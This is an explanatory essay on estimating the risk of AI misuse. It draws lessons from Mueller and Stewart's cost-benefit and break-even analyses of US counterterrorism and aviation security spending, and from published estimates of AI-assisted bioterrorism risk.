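# Sizing the risk of AI misuse: lessons from estimates of the terrorism threat

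## What has to be known to size a threat?

Sizing a threat means estimating how likely a deliberate attack is and how much harm it would do, usually to help a government or company decide how much to spend on prevention. Overestimating the threat wastes money and, when the danger comes from a technology, also restricts its beneficial uses. Underestimating it leaves people unprotected. The United States faced this problem after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, put the rise in its domestic counterterrorism budget over the next decade at about $75 billion a year. AI companies and governments now face the same problem in estimating the harm that people might do with AI systems.

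The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Because AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. No formula removes the dilemma, but any decision about whether to spend implies some view of how large the danger is, and it helps to state that view openly. Mueller and Stewart, a political scientist and a specialist in the reliability of infrastructure, complain that American counterterrorism agencies generally identified a possible source of harm and tried to do something about it without estimating how probable the harm was or how much of it their efforts would remove.

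### What counts as AI misuse

AI misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The term excludes accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, and cases where an AI system acts against its developers' intent.

The kind of AI misuse that causes most alarm is help with biological and chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI systems can already provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, though it remains hard to judge how much material barriers still hold people back. Biological and chemical weapons belong to a wider group called CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. A CBRN weapon can be any size. A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is a CBRN weapon that can kill very large numbers of people, although many sources use the term for any CBRN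 weapon, even a poisoned letter.

AI can find flaws in software and write malicious code, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use it in cyberattacks. Its use for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is more ordinary and better documented, but there are still few systematic figures on how common and how severe these harms are.

*AI and Bomb Plots*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, separates two ways future AI could raise the risk of conventional attacks with bombs and guns: by making plotters more skilled, or by making them harder to detect. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) stresses skill. It argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, so better access to information could make small plots as lethal as the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. The article does not measure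 how much AI helps.

### Expected loss

Fraud causes harm through many small losses, while the main fear about biological weapons is a single event that may never happen. To compare them, an analyst needs a common measure, usually expected loss. This is the probability of each kind of harmful event in a given period multiplied by the loss if it happens, summed over all the kinds. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million a year.

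For terrorism, the standard version comes from RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), in which Henry Willis and three colleagues at the American research institute proposed that the Department of Homeland Security define risk as expected annual consequences:

*risk = P(attack occurs) × P(damage, if an attack occurs) × average damage, if there is any*

The three factors are threat, vulnerability and consequence. Under this definition, threat requires both intent and capability. A tool that gives a dangerous skill to a million people who wish nobody harm does not increase the threat by doing so.

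Work on AI misuse divides the probability more finely. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build each of their models of cyberattack from four factors:

*expected loss per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success*

In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, each attempt has a 3% chance of success, and each success causes a loss of $2 million. That gives 1,000 attempts, 30 successes and $60 million in losses a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses much the same multiplication, with one term for the extra volume of attacks that AI makes possible and another for how exposed the world is when the model is released in a given way.

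Dividing the risk into factors is useful because AI can affect any of them. It might bring in people who would not otherwise have tried, let each person try more often, open up more valuable targets, or raise the chance of success. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had, usually the internet. It is only one input to the formula, so a large uplift may change the expected loss only slightly if few people want to do the task.

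The chance of success usually depends on several steps. A would-be attacker may have to obtain materials, make a weapon, test it, deliver it and avoid arrest throughout. A plot can look feasible at every step and still be unlikely to succeed. Suppose there are five steps, and a person who reaches each one has an even chance of getting past it. The chance of getting past all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

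Multiplying the chances also magnifies improvements. Raising each of the five chances from 50% to 70% raises the total from 3% to 17%, more than a fivefold increase. If AI makes one step certain and leaves the other four alone, the total only doubles, to 6%. And if one step has a 1% chance that AI does not affect, the total cannot exceed 1% however much AI helps with the others. This is why much of the argument about biological weapons concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. If tacit knowledge is the step most likely to fail, a model that writes excellent instructions changes the estimate little, but one that can coach people through that step raises it much more.

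Two mistakes are easy to make with such chains. The first is to use the whole population's average chance of success at every step, which makes the total too low. Someone who has passed three hard steps is probably more capable than the average person who started, so the fourth step should use the chance of success among those who reach it. The second is to forget that the 3% applies to a single attempt. If twenty groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 47%.

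RAND concedes that expected loss, as an average, often misrepresents the risk from rare and extreme events. This is a problem for terrorism because its losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Looking at the extreme cases directly doesn't easily solve the problem, because with so little history the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

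### What a precaution is worth

Deciding how much to spend on a security measure requires knowing both the expected loss and the risk reduction, which is the share of that loss the measure would remove. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) use the example of a dangerous curve on a road, where warning signs make an accident less likely and a crash barrier makes it less harmful. The benefit of either measure is the probability of an accident without it, times the loss from an accident, times the risk reduction. If accidents on the curve cost $1 million a year on average and a barrier removes 40% of that, the barrier is worth $400,000 a year.

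When nobody knows how likely an attack is, analysts can use break-even analysis to calculate the number or probability of attacks that would justify a measure's cost. A road barrier that costs $50,000 a year and halves the damage of a $1 million accident pays for itself if there would be at least one such accident every ten years, and a local official may well be able to judge whether that is plausible. Terrorism is harder to assess than road accidents in one respect, because attackers can respond to a barrier by going somewhere else.

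To measure deaths in money, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the total value of small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this as the current American figure for analyses with a 2025 base year.

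The monetary value that analysts assign to a saved life is a convention. A study for the Department of Homeland Security, cited by Mueller and Stewart, arrived at about $7 million in 2013 dollars but suggested that the value might be doubled for risks that people find involuntary and dreadful. Doubling it halves the number of lives that a counterterrorism programme must save to justify its cost. Not every regulator still prices health this way. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency was abandoning its calculation of the economic benefits to health when it sets air pollution limits.

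### Where the probabilities come from

The natural starting point for estimating a probability is the base rate, or how often that kind of event has happened in the past. If a town has had four floods in a century, the base rate is 4% a year. The set of past cases used to calculate the rate is called the reference class, and choosing it can matter more than any later refinement of the estimate. For example, the flood rate since the town built a dam may be very different from the rate since records began.

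Estimates of the risk from terrorism depend heavily on which years are counted. In the figures that Mueller and Stewart compiled, an American's annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack was 1 in 101,000 in 2001 but averaged 1 in 4 million from 1970 to 2012. Of the 3,292 deaths in those 43 years, 2,982 came in 2001. Without that year, the average falls to about seven deaths a year. Whether to leave it out is a judgement about whether such an attack could happen again, which can't be calculated from these figures.

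An event that has never happened has a base rate of zero, but hardly anyone would accept zero as its probability. To address this, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds reference classes from other domains and combines them with historical cases and expert judgement. The quality of the estimate depends on how good the analogies and the experts are.

Calibration tests a forecaster's judgement by comparing their stated probabilities with how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about seven times in ten. *Superforecasters* are generalist forecasters who earned the name through measured records of this kind of accuracy.

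National security officials do much worse, at least when they answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. The errors were larger at the top of the scale, so the officials were especially prone to believing false statements, which the study connects with the inflation of threats. But these were survey answers, mostly about current facts, and a finished intelligence assessment gets far more work. The article also cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence staff, who were too cautious. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to discount every official warning by a third.

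### Relative and absolute change

Research on AI misuse often produces a relative figure, such as a doubling or a fivefold rise. Readers can't judge the size of the danger from that figure alone. Suppose that AI raises the yearly chance of some attack from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. If the attack would do $500 million of damage, roughly what Mueller and Stewart estimate for the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, the expected loss rises from $50,000 a year to $250,000, an increase few governments would notice. If the attack is an atomic explosion at Grand Central Station in New York, for which they quote a loss of $5 trillion, the same fivefold rise increases the expected loss from $500 million a year to $2.5 billion.

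Righetti's estimate for biological attacks has this second shape. It covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It supposes that a future AI system enables many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is nearly a sevenfold increase, but it is less than one percentage point, and there would still be no such epidemic in 99 years out of 100. Because Righetti assumes that such an epidemic would kill around 2.5 million people, expected deaths rise by about 12,000 a year, a loss of roughly $100 billion. (The figures come from a simulation over wide ranges, so they do not multiply out exactly.) A reader who saw only "sevenfold" would get a quite different impression from one who saw only "1%", although both numbers are correct.

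### Warnings after which nothing happened

If an expert gives a 10% chance of a major attack next year and none happens, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, since it implied a 90% chance of a quiet year. Even a long calm can be weak evidence, because a danger with a 1% yearly chance will produce fifty quiet years in a row about 60% of the time. Higher estimates are easier to test. If the expert had said 20% a year, ten quiet years in a row would have had only an 11% chance, and it would be fair to start doubting the estimate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* gives the example of a general who puts his chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. One battle cannot show whether he judged badly or was unlucky. The remedy is to examine many such judgements together, but for catastrophes there may never be enough cases to do so.

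A harder problem is that a warning can prevent the event it predicts. When people take precautions and no attack comes, the warning looks foolish. Mueller and Stewart face this objection when they point out that Islamist extremists had killed 19 people in the United States since September 2001. They acknowledge that defenders of counterterrorism spending might say the spending kept the number low, but they think others might find that "a very considerable stretch".

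Besides the death toll, Mueller and Stewart consider some 54 plots or attacks that had come to light, which give some idea of what the plotters could do. They accept that more of the plots would probably have succeeded without counterterrorism spending, but find it implausible that many would have done damage on the scale of $500 million. They also note that passengers, not government programmes, stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009. This is the right sort of evidence, because foiled plots leave a record, but it omits anyone who thought about an attack and gave up at the sight of the security.

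There is already a similar case in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If no such attack follows, its absence alone will not show whether the safeguards worked or the models never offered enough help to matter.

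Forecasters can reduce the confusion by stating what they assume about precautions. Righetti's 1.0% estimate assumes no further mitigations, so if more are adopted, years without an attack do not refute it. A careless estimate with the same condition would be just as hard to refute. This makes it more important to know how much a model without safeguards helps a novice in a controlled trial, and how many serious attempts the safeguards have blocked, because neither measurement requires waiting for an attack.

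## Was the rise in American homeland security spending worth its cost?

In 2006 a senior economist at the Department of Homeland Security admitted that the department knew little about the overall costs and benefits of homeland security. Two years later Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, tried to estimate them from public figures. They divided the rise in yearly federal spending since 2001, which they put at $32.1 billion, by the number of lives it might be saving each year.

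The number of lives saved was hard to estimate, since nobody can count the people who would have died in attacks that never happened. Stewart and Mueller started from the 3,338 people whom terrorists killed in the United States from 1970 through 2001, nearly all of them in the Oklahoma City bombing and the September 11 attacks. That averages 104 deaths a year. If the new spending had halved that rate, it was saving 52 lives a year at $617 million each. If it had ended terrorism altogether, it was saving 104 lives a year at $309 million each. For an upper bound, they supposed that it had prevented a second September 11 in six years, which would mean 500 lives saved a year at $64 million each. They also estimated how many people would have died if nine plots that the authorities claimed to have foiled had succeeded. The total was 1,500 deaths in six years, or 250 a year, half the upper bound.

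American regulators typically accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the spending cost at least six times too much even under the most favourable guess. Regulators do sometimes exceed this range. The federal asbestos ban of 1989 cost $132 million per life saved, in 1995 dollars. Stewart and Mueller estimate that working smoke alarms in every American home would save 890 lives a year for $178 million.

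The 2008 paper leaves out weapons of mass destruction. Stewart and Mueller reasoned that most of the effort against such weapons goes into police work and the control of nuclear material, much of it abroad, and that the homeland security budget does not cover this work. When they later included nuclear attacks, the result was much less one-sided.

### The break-even number of attacks

Anyone could dispute a guess about lives saved. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, avoided having to make one by using break-even analysis, and they revised the calculation in their 2014 article. Suppose that with no counterterrorism at all there would be *N* successful attacks a year, that each would cost *L*, and that the new spending removes a share *r* of the loss. The yearly benefit of the spending is then *N × L × r*. It breaks even when the benefit equals the yearly cost, *C*:

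*N × L × r = C, so N = C / (L × r)*

For *C*, Mueller and Stewart use $75 billion: $50 billion in extra federal spending on homeland security, $15 billion in extra intelligence work on threats inside the country, and $10 billion from state and local governments. They set *r* at 50%. An attack like the Boston Marathon bombing, at $500 million, gives

*N = $75 billion / ($500 million × 0.5) = 300 attacks a year*

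or nearly one a day. For the London transport bombings of 2005, which killed 52 commuters, they use a loss of $5 billion, and *N* falls to 30. For September 11 they use $200 billion, and *N* is 0.75, or three such attacks every four years.

These are the attacks that would have to occur in a country with no counterterrorism. The new spending stops only half of them, so it would have to avert 150 Boston-size attacks a year, or 15 London-size. In symbols, the number of attacks averted is *N × r*, which equals *C / L* and so does not depend on the risk reduction, *r*. Whatever share of attacks the new measures stop, they have to prevent $75 billion of losses a year to justify their annual cost of $75 billion.

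The 2011 versions blur the distinction between attacks that would have to occur and attacks that the new spending would have to avert. The best-known figure in Mueller and Stewart's book is that the spending would have to foil 1,667 attacks a year costing $100 million each, more than four a day. By their own formula, 1,667 attacks would have to occur, and the spending would have to avert 750 of them, or about two a day. That is still a huge number, but less than half the one people quote.

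The table applies the 2014 assumptions to all six kinds of attack in the article. The last column shows how many attacks would still succeed if old and new security measures together stopped 95% of them, as Mueller and Stewart assume.

| Attack | Assumed loss | Would occur with no counterterrorism | New spending must avert | Would still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year | 75 a year |
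| Boston bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year | 15 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year | 3 every 2 years |
| September 11, 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 2.7 years | 1 every 27 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 13 years | 1 every 133 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 67 years | 1 every 667 years |

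### What the calculation assumes

The 95% has two parts. Mueller and Stewart credit 45% to the security measures that existed before September 2001 and to the greater alertness of the public afterwards, and the other 50% to the new spending. So of 300 Boston-size attacks, the older measures and the public would stop 135, the new spending would stop 150, and 15 would succeed. (In 2011 they had split it the other way, with 50% for the older measures and 45% for the new.)

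Nobody has measured either share. Mueller and Stewart argue that people usually adopt the cheapest and most effective precautions first. They cite a study of shopping centres in which reporting suspicious packages reduced the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances, which costs far more, reduced it by 15%. In the book they also quote Michael Sheehan, a former deputy commissioner for counterterrorism in New York City, who thought the big successes since 2001 owed little to the new programmes. His opinion is informed, but he is only one official.

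The answer does not depend much on the split. The risk reduction cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 50% can at most halve the number of attacks required to justify the spending. As an extreme case, Mueller and Stewart assumed in the book that the new spending reduced risk by 74.9% and all measures together reduced it by 99.9%. The number of attacks required fell from 1,667 a year to 1,001.

The $75 billion estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It omits about $10 billion a year spent by private companies, another $10 billion in time that passengers lose at airport screening, $4 billion in terrorism insurance premiums, and at least $30 billion in lost economic output. It also omits about 500 extra road deaths a year among people who drive short distances to avoid airports, which Mueller and Stewart value at about $3 billion. Including all of these raises the 2009 total to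 $132 billion and the break-even number of Boston-size attacks from 300 to 528. Neither total includes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost $150 billion in 2009 alone.

A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested doubling the value of a life lost to terrorism. That would matter for an attack like Fort Hood, where almost all the loss came from deaths and injuries. It would change the total for September 11 much less, because lost lives make up only $20 billion of the $200 billion loss, and the rest is property damage and harm to the economy.

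### How much does one attack cost?

The number of attacks needed to justify the spending depends far more on the assumed loss per attack than on the assumed risk reduction. In 2011 Mueller and Stewart illustrated their figure of 1,667 attacks with the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, and called $100 million a high estimate of the loss from small successful attacks. In 2014 they put the loss for the same car bomb, along with the Boston bombing, at roughly $500 million, and the number of attacks fell to 300. Raising the risk reduction, *r*, from 45% to 50% accounts for about a tenth of that fall, and the higher loss accounts for the rest. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart 2011) had already put the loss for the Times Square bomb at $100 million to $1 billion, a tenfold range.

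The Boston bombing shows why such estimates vary so much. It killed three people, compared with thirteen at Fort Hood, but the police searched for the bombers for nearly four days while businesses stayed closed and travellers cancelled their visits. Boston produces close to $1 billion of goods and services a day, so losing 5% or 10% of that for several days would cost roughly $50 million to $100 million a day. Much of the loss from an attack depends on how people and governments react to it, and they may react more or less strongly to the next one.

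The extreme case of overreaction is war. Mueller and Stewart grant that if an attack provoked another war as expensive as the one in Iraq, the calculation would be roughly the same as for a nuclear bomb at Grand Central. They conclude that avoiding overreaction is by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure. They may be right, but a government that doubts that it or its successor would show restraint has a reason to pay more to prevent the attack.

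### The largest attacks decide the verdict

No plausible change to the assumptions makes the new spending worth its cost if it prevents only ordinary bombings and shootings. The bottom row of the table shows a case where it is worth the cost. If terrorists would otherwise destroy the middle of New York with a nuclear bomb once every 33 years, and the new spending halves that risk, it pays for itself even if it stops no other attacks.

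Including smaller attacks hardly changes this, even if they are assumed to be frequent. If the added spending cut the risk by 50%, it would break even only if the attacks that would otherwise occur cost $150 billion a year in total. Suppose that without it there would be ten Boston-size attacks and one London-size attack every year, and a September 11 every ten years. Together they would cost $30 billion a year, a fifth of what is needed. A nuclear bomb at Grand Central every 42 years would make up the other $120 billion. Whether the spending was worth its cost therefore depends on the probability of the very largest attacks, which a break-even table does not estimate.

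People who supported the spending in 2001 expected very large attacks. Rudy Giuliani, New York's mayor at the time, later recalled that security experts foresaw "dozens and dozens and multi-years of attacks like this", and according to intelligence estimates, as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. If these forecasts had been right, $75 billion a year would have been well worth spending.

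Mueller and Stewart think the chance of a terrorist nuclear bomb is very small. They argue that anyone who thinks such an attack is dangerously likely should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, rather than on guarding thousands of targets against ordinary bombs. The budget gives their argument some support. The Stimson Center's *Counterterrorism Spending*, by a study group that included Mueller, reports that 39% of federal homeland security spending from 2002 through 2017 went to border and transport security and 32% to protecting critical infrastructure. Only 10% went to what the government classed as defending against catastrophic threats. Some border spending might also help catch a nuclear device, but it is hard to believe that the budget as a whole halves the risk of a nuclear attack. If the true reduction were 5%, the spending would be justified only if a Grand Central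 bomb were otherwise expected about every three years, instead of every 33.

Smaller increases in security spending are easier to justify. In the 2011 book, Britain's extra spending of about $5 billion a year breaks even if the country faces an attack the size of September 11 about once every 20 years, while the American increase needs nearly one a year to break even. Britain was spending an extra $80 per person and the United States $244, although Britain arguably faced the greater threat.

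### Where were all the plots?

A threat large enough to justify the spending should leave signs. The last column of the table shows that if London-size attacks were just frequent enough to justify the $75 billion, three would succeed every two years, even with security measures that worked 95% of the time. At 52 deaths each, they would have killed about 1,900 people by 2026, many times the actual toll. If the measures worked better than that, fewer attacks would succeed, but the police would be breaking up a London-size plot every few weeks, and there should be a similar number of arrests and trials.

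Mueller and Stewart counted 54 Islamist cases and 19 deaths in the twelve years after September 11 and found nothing like that. Sixteen of the victims were shot, and three were killed by primitive homemade bombs. Some plotters planned only to leave a grenade in a shopping-mall bin or shoot at a military recruiting office. Others dreamed of bringing down the Brooklyn Bridge but had no apparent means of doing so.

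This count includes only what became public, and officials have often hinted at more. After September 11, senior officials received the Threat Matrix, a daily spreadsheet of thousands of leads. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote that believing even half of it could drive a person crazy. Mueller and Stewart suspect that reading these raw leads convinced officials that many undisclosed plots existed. They point out that the police usually publicise the plots they break up, and that it would be odd if only the big ones stayed secret. The journalist Dana Priest, who often heard such claims, asked officials for examples of foiled plots, even in general terms, and received none. An agency might have good reasons to protect a source for a year or two, but it is much harder to see how it could hide dozens of large plots a year for more than a decade, given all the defendants and lawyers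 involved.

Another possibility is that prosecutors charged terrorists with something else. By one FBI estimate, only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges, and the rest end in lesser charges such as immigration violations. Some of those people were deported, and nobody knows what they did next. Others served short sentences in the United States and were released. None of them appears later among the 54 cases, so either they were never terrorists or a minor conviction deterred them.

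Deterrence is harder to rule out. Mueller and Stewart accept that security has diverted some attackers from well-guarded military bases to recruiting offices in cities. But people gather in so many places that a determined attacker who avoids one target can easily find another. They also ask why there were so few plots in the first months after September 11, before most of the new measures were working. This is a good objection to the idea that the measures deterred homegrown attackers, but a weaker one for al-Qaeda, because the war in Afghanistan began within weeks and may have disrupted the group. If so, that disruption was not a benefit of the $75 billion, which excludes the war.

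A final objection is that the police may catch only the foolish terrorists. Mueller and Stewart reply that the clever ones have had more than a decade to attack and have not done so. They suggest that intelligent people may see that killing strangers would damage their own cause. This is a convincing argument against the existence of hundreds of hidden plotters, but it does not rule out a single capable group that needs years to prepare, like the one that carried out the September 11 attacks.

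### The count since 2014

The years just after Mueller and Stewart's article were worse than the ones they had studied. They had counted 19 people killed in the United States by Muslim extremists since September 11. By 2018 the Stimson Center's count was 100, or about six a year. New America's *Terrorism Cases* reports that the rise of the Islamic State (ISIS) brought an unprecedented surge in terrorism cases, and that cases have declined since the group's peak. *Muslim-American Involvement with Violent Extremism, 2001-2025* (Kurzman 2026) puts the total killed at 159, in a period with 399,067 murders.

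Even with a death toll eight times as high, the new spending cost more than $1 billion per life saved, if Kurzman's 159 deaths are the 5% that all the security measures failed to prevent. In that case, there would have been about 3,200 deaths in 24 years without any measures. The new spending, at $75 billion a year, would have prevented half of them, or about 65 a year. The cost per life saved is higher than in the middle estimate of 2008, mainly because spending is now higher and the toll no longer includes September 11 itself.

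Recent counts disagree about the trend, partly because they count different things:

- The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Foreign, Domestic, and Homegrown Violent Extremism* (2025) lists more than 60 cases linked to or inspired by foreign terrorist organisations between April 2021 and December 2025. These include people who gave material support or received training, so the figure is not comparable with Mueller and Stewart's 54.
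- ADL's *How Islamist Terror Threats Have Evolved* (2026) covers only Islamist plots and attacks. It has three in 2023, eight in 2024, five in 2025 and another five by 8 September 2026.
- ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) takes in every ideology and some violence driven by personal grievance. It has 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, with 50 people killed, about four times as many as in 2024.

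The last of these is the broadest, but its 35 disrupted plots are still far fewer than the 150 Boston-size attacks the new spending would have to avert each year. Most of the plots would presumably have done much less damage than the Boston bombing.

One bad year is also weak evidence of a trend. A man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 and killed 14 people, but CSIS's *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States*, written after the attack, concludes that jihadist terrorism in the country is not resurgent. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* covers fatal attacks of all ideologies from 1975 through 2025 and finds no statistically significant increase in their frequency. Of the 3,577 people killed in those 51 years, 88% died in the September 11 attacks or the Oklahoma City bombing. Mueller and Stewart's problem therefore remains, because the smaller attacks,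 though now better documented, never accounted for much of the loss.

Less is known about what the country now spends. According to the Stimson Center, federal homeland security spending rose from $16 billion in 2001 to a peak of $74 billion in 2009, and was still about $71 billion in 2017. The total from 2002 through 2017 was $978.5 billion, not counting state and local spending or the wars. Congress then replaced the government-wide report behind these figures with one on cybersecurity spending, so the series ends in 2017.

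## What do studies of single security measures show, and what can break-even analysis miss?

The rise in homeland security spending is hard to justify as a whole, but some of the measures adopted since 2001 are cheap and probably effective. Two of the post-2001 measures were meant to stop hijackers from crashing another airliner into a building. Airlines fitted strong, locked cockpit doors, and the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights, grew from 33 officers to several thousand.

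Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* compared hardened cockpit doors with air marshals in 2008. The doors cost about $40 million a year and the marshals $900 million, including what airlines lose by giving marshals free seats. Stewart and Mueller assumed that security before boarding would stop half of all hijackings. They divided the other half equally among the doors, the marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew, or 16.67% each. But they assumed marshals would be on only one flight in ten, so they cut the marshals' share to 1.67%. They also assumed that without the new security, an attack like September 11 would happen every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year. On these assumptions, the doors save 50 lives a year at $800,000 each, and the marshals save five at $180 million each.

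The equal shares are guesses, but they could be badly wrong without changing the result. Even if the doors reduced the risk by only 1.33%, they would cost less than $10 million per life saved, which is the top of the range that regulators usually accept. The marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if no other aviation security measure worked.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, built a more detailed model. In the model, eleven kinds of security before boarding each stop 10% of hijackings, and together they stop 69%. Adding the passengers, the crew and the locked door raises the total to 93%. The marshals are again on one flight in ten and always succeed there, so they stop a tenth of the remaining 7%. This is less than 1% of all hijackings, which Stewart and Mueller round up to 1%. By then the marshals cost $1.2 billion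 a year. Assuming a loss of $50 billion per hijacked airliner, they break even only if 2.4 hijackings a year would succeed without any aviation security.

Two cheaper measures do much better in the same model. One is a light barrier that closes off the front of the cabin while the cockpit door is open, for example when a pilot goes to the toilet. The other is a programme that trains volunteer pilots to carry guns. Stewart and Mueller propose fitting the barriers, doubling the number of armed pilots and cutting the number of marshals by three-quarters, which would reduce the risk by 5.8%. Keeping all the marshals would cost another $900 million a year and raise the reduction to 5.9%. This comparison is the best argument against the marshals because it doesn't require an estimate of how often terrorists would attack.

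### Body scanners and the FBI

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, began installing full-body scanners widely after the failed underwear bombing of 2009. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) estimated that the scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year once 1,800 were in use. Most of the cost is for staff. Each machine cost $170,000 and needed three full-time employees, according to Business Travel News' *GAO Cites DHS Rush To Roll Out Advanced Passenger Screening Systems*.

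Stewart and Mueller assumed that the scanners reduce the risk of a bombing by 5% to 10% and that a bombing costs $2 billion to $50 billion. Using average figures, the scanners pay for themselves if bombers would otherwise destroy more than one airliner from an American airport every two years. For 90% certainty that the scanners pay for themselves, that rate would have to be between 1.6 and 3.3 airliners a year. Some evidence supports the low figure for risk reduction. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, doubted that a scanner would have found the underwear bomb. The BBC set off the same amount of explosive in an old airliner on the ground, and the blast did not break through the fuselage. The bomber had also boarded his flight abroad, so a scanner at an American airport could not have caught him.

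The FBI spends close to $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, more than it spends on its criminal division. Mueller and Stewart assume that this work removes 90% of the risk from terrorism, which they say is generous. The spending then breaks even if the country would otherwise suffer one attack the size of September 11 every 60 years, or six or seven attacks like the London bombings every decade. If the FBI removes only 50% of the risk, the spending breaks even if the country would otherwise suffer an attack the size of September 11 every 33 years.

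The table compares these results. The row for cockpit doors combines the cost and risk reduction from 2008 with the $50 billion loss from 2013. The last column is the yearly cost divided by the loss from one attack.

| Measure | Cost a year | Assumed risk reduction | Assumed loss per attack | Would have to occur without security | Measure must avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary cockpit barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | $50 billion | 1 every 200 years | 1 every 3,700 years |
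| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.67% | $50 billion | 1 every 200 years | 1 every 1,250 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | $50 billion | 1 every 50 years | 1 every 2,300 years |
| FBI counterterrorism | $3 billion | 90% | $200 billion | 1 every 60 years | 1 every 67 years |
| Full-body scanners | $1.2 billion | 5–10% | $2–50 billion | More than 1 every 2 years | 1 every 22 years |
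| Federal air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | $50 billion | 2.4 a year | 1 every 42 years |

### How much does each measure really reduce the risk?

The last two columns give very different impressions of the air marshals. A country with 2.4 successful hijackings a year is hard to imagine, but preventing one every 42 years sounds plausible for a good security service. The figures differ because Stewart and Mueller credit the marshals with only a small share of the prevention. The assumed risk reduction made little difference to the conclusion about the whole $75 billion, but for single measures it ranges from 1% to 90% and largely determines which ones pass.

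It also depends on the order in which the analyst counts the measures. In the model, the marshals get credit only for stopping hijackers who have got past everything else. If they were counted first, they would stop 10% of all hijackings, and their break-even point would be one every four years instead of 2.4 a year. By contrast, the FBI's 90% is a share of the whole risk, as if no other agency had stopped anyone, although the same article attributes only 50% to all the new spending together. The FBI is probably a better buy than the marshals, because it works against every kind of plot, but these figures exaggerate the difference.

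In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) estimate the effect of 16 kinds of security on a plot to bomb an airliner. They had little data, so they chose verbal ratings and converted them into numbers, such as 25% for "probably not" and 50% for "chances about even". They gave the FBI and police 25%. After allowing for everything else that might stop the plot, they estimate that the work of the FBI and police removes 2.3% of the risk.

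This time Stewart and Mueller assumed a probability of attack instead of solving for one. Nobody had tried to bomb an airliner in the United States for decades, but because of plots that began abroad, they assumed two attacks in the 16 years from 2002 to 2017 and rounded the result up to 15% a year. With a loss of $25 billion per bombing, each dollar spent on the FBI and police returns 69 cents in benefits. A dollar spent on bomb-sniffing dogs returns 44 cents, on checkpoint screening 15 cents, and on air marshals 2 cents. Stewart and Mueller still pass the FBI, police and dogs because they accept any measure that returns at least a third of its cost. Only two measures meet the ordinary standard of returning at least their full cost. One is resistance by passengers and crew, which is almost free, and the other is PreCheck, a programme that gives low-risk travellers a quicker check and saves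 money.

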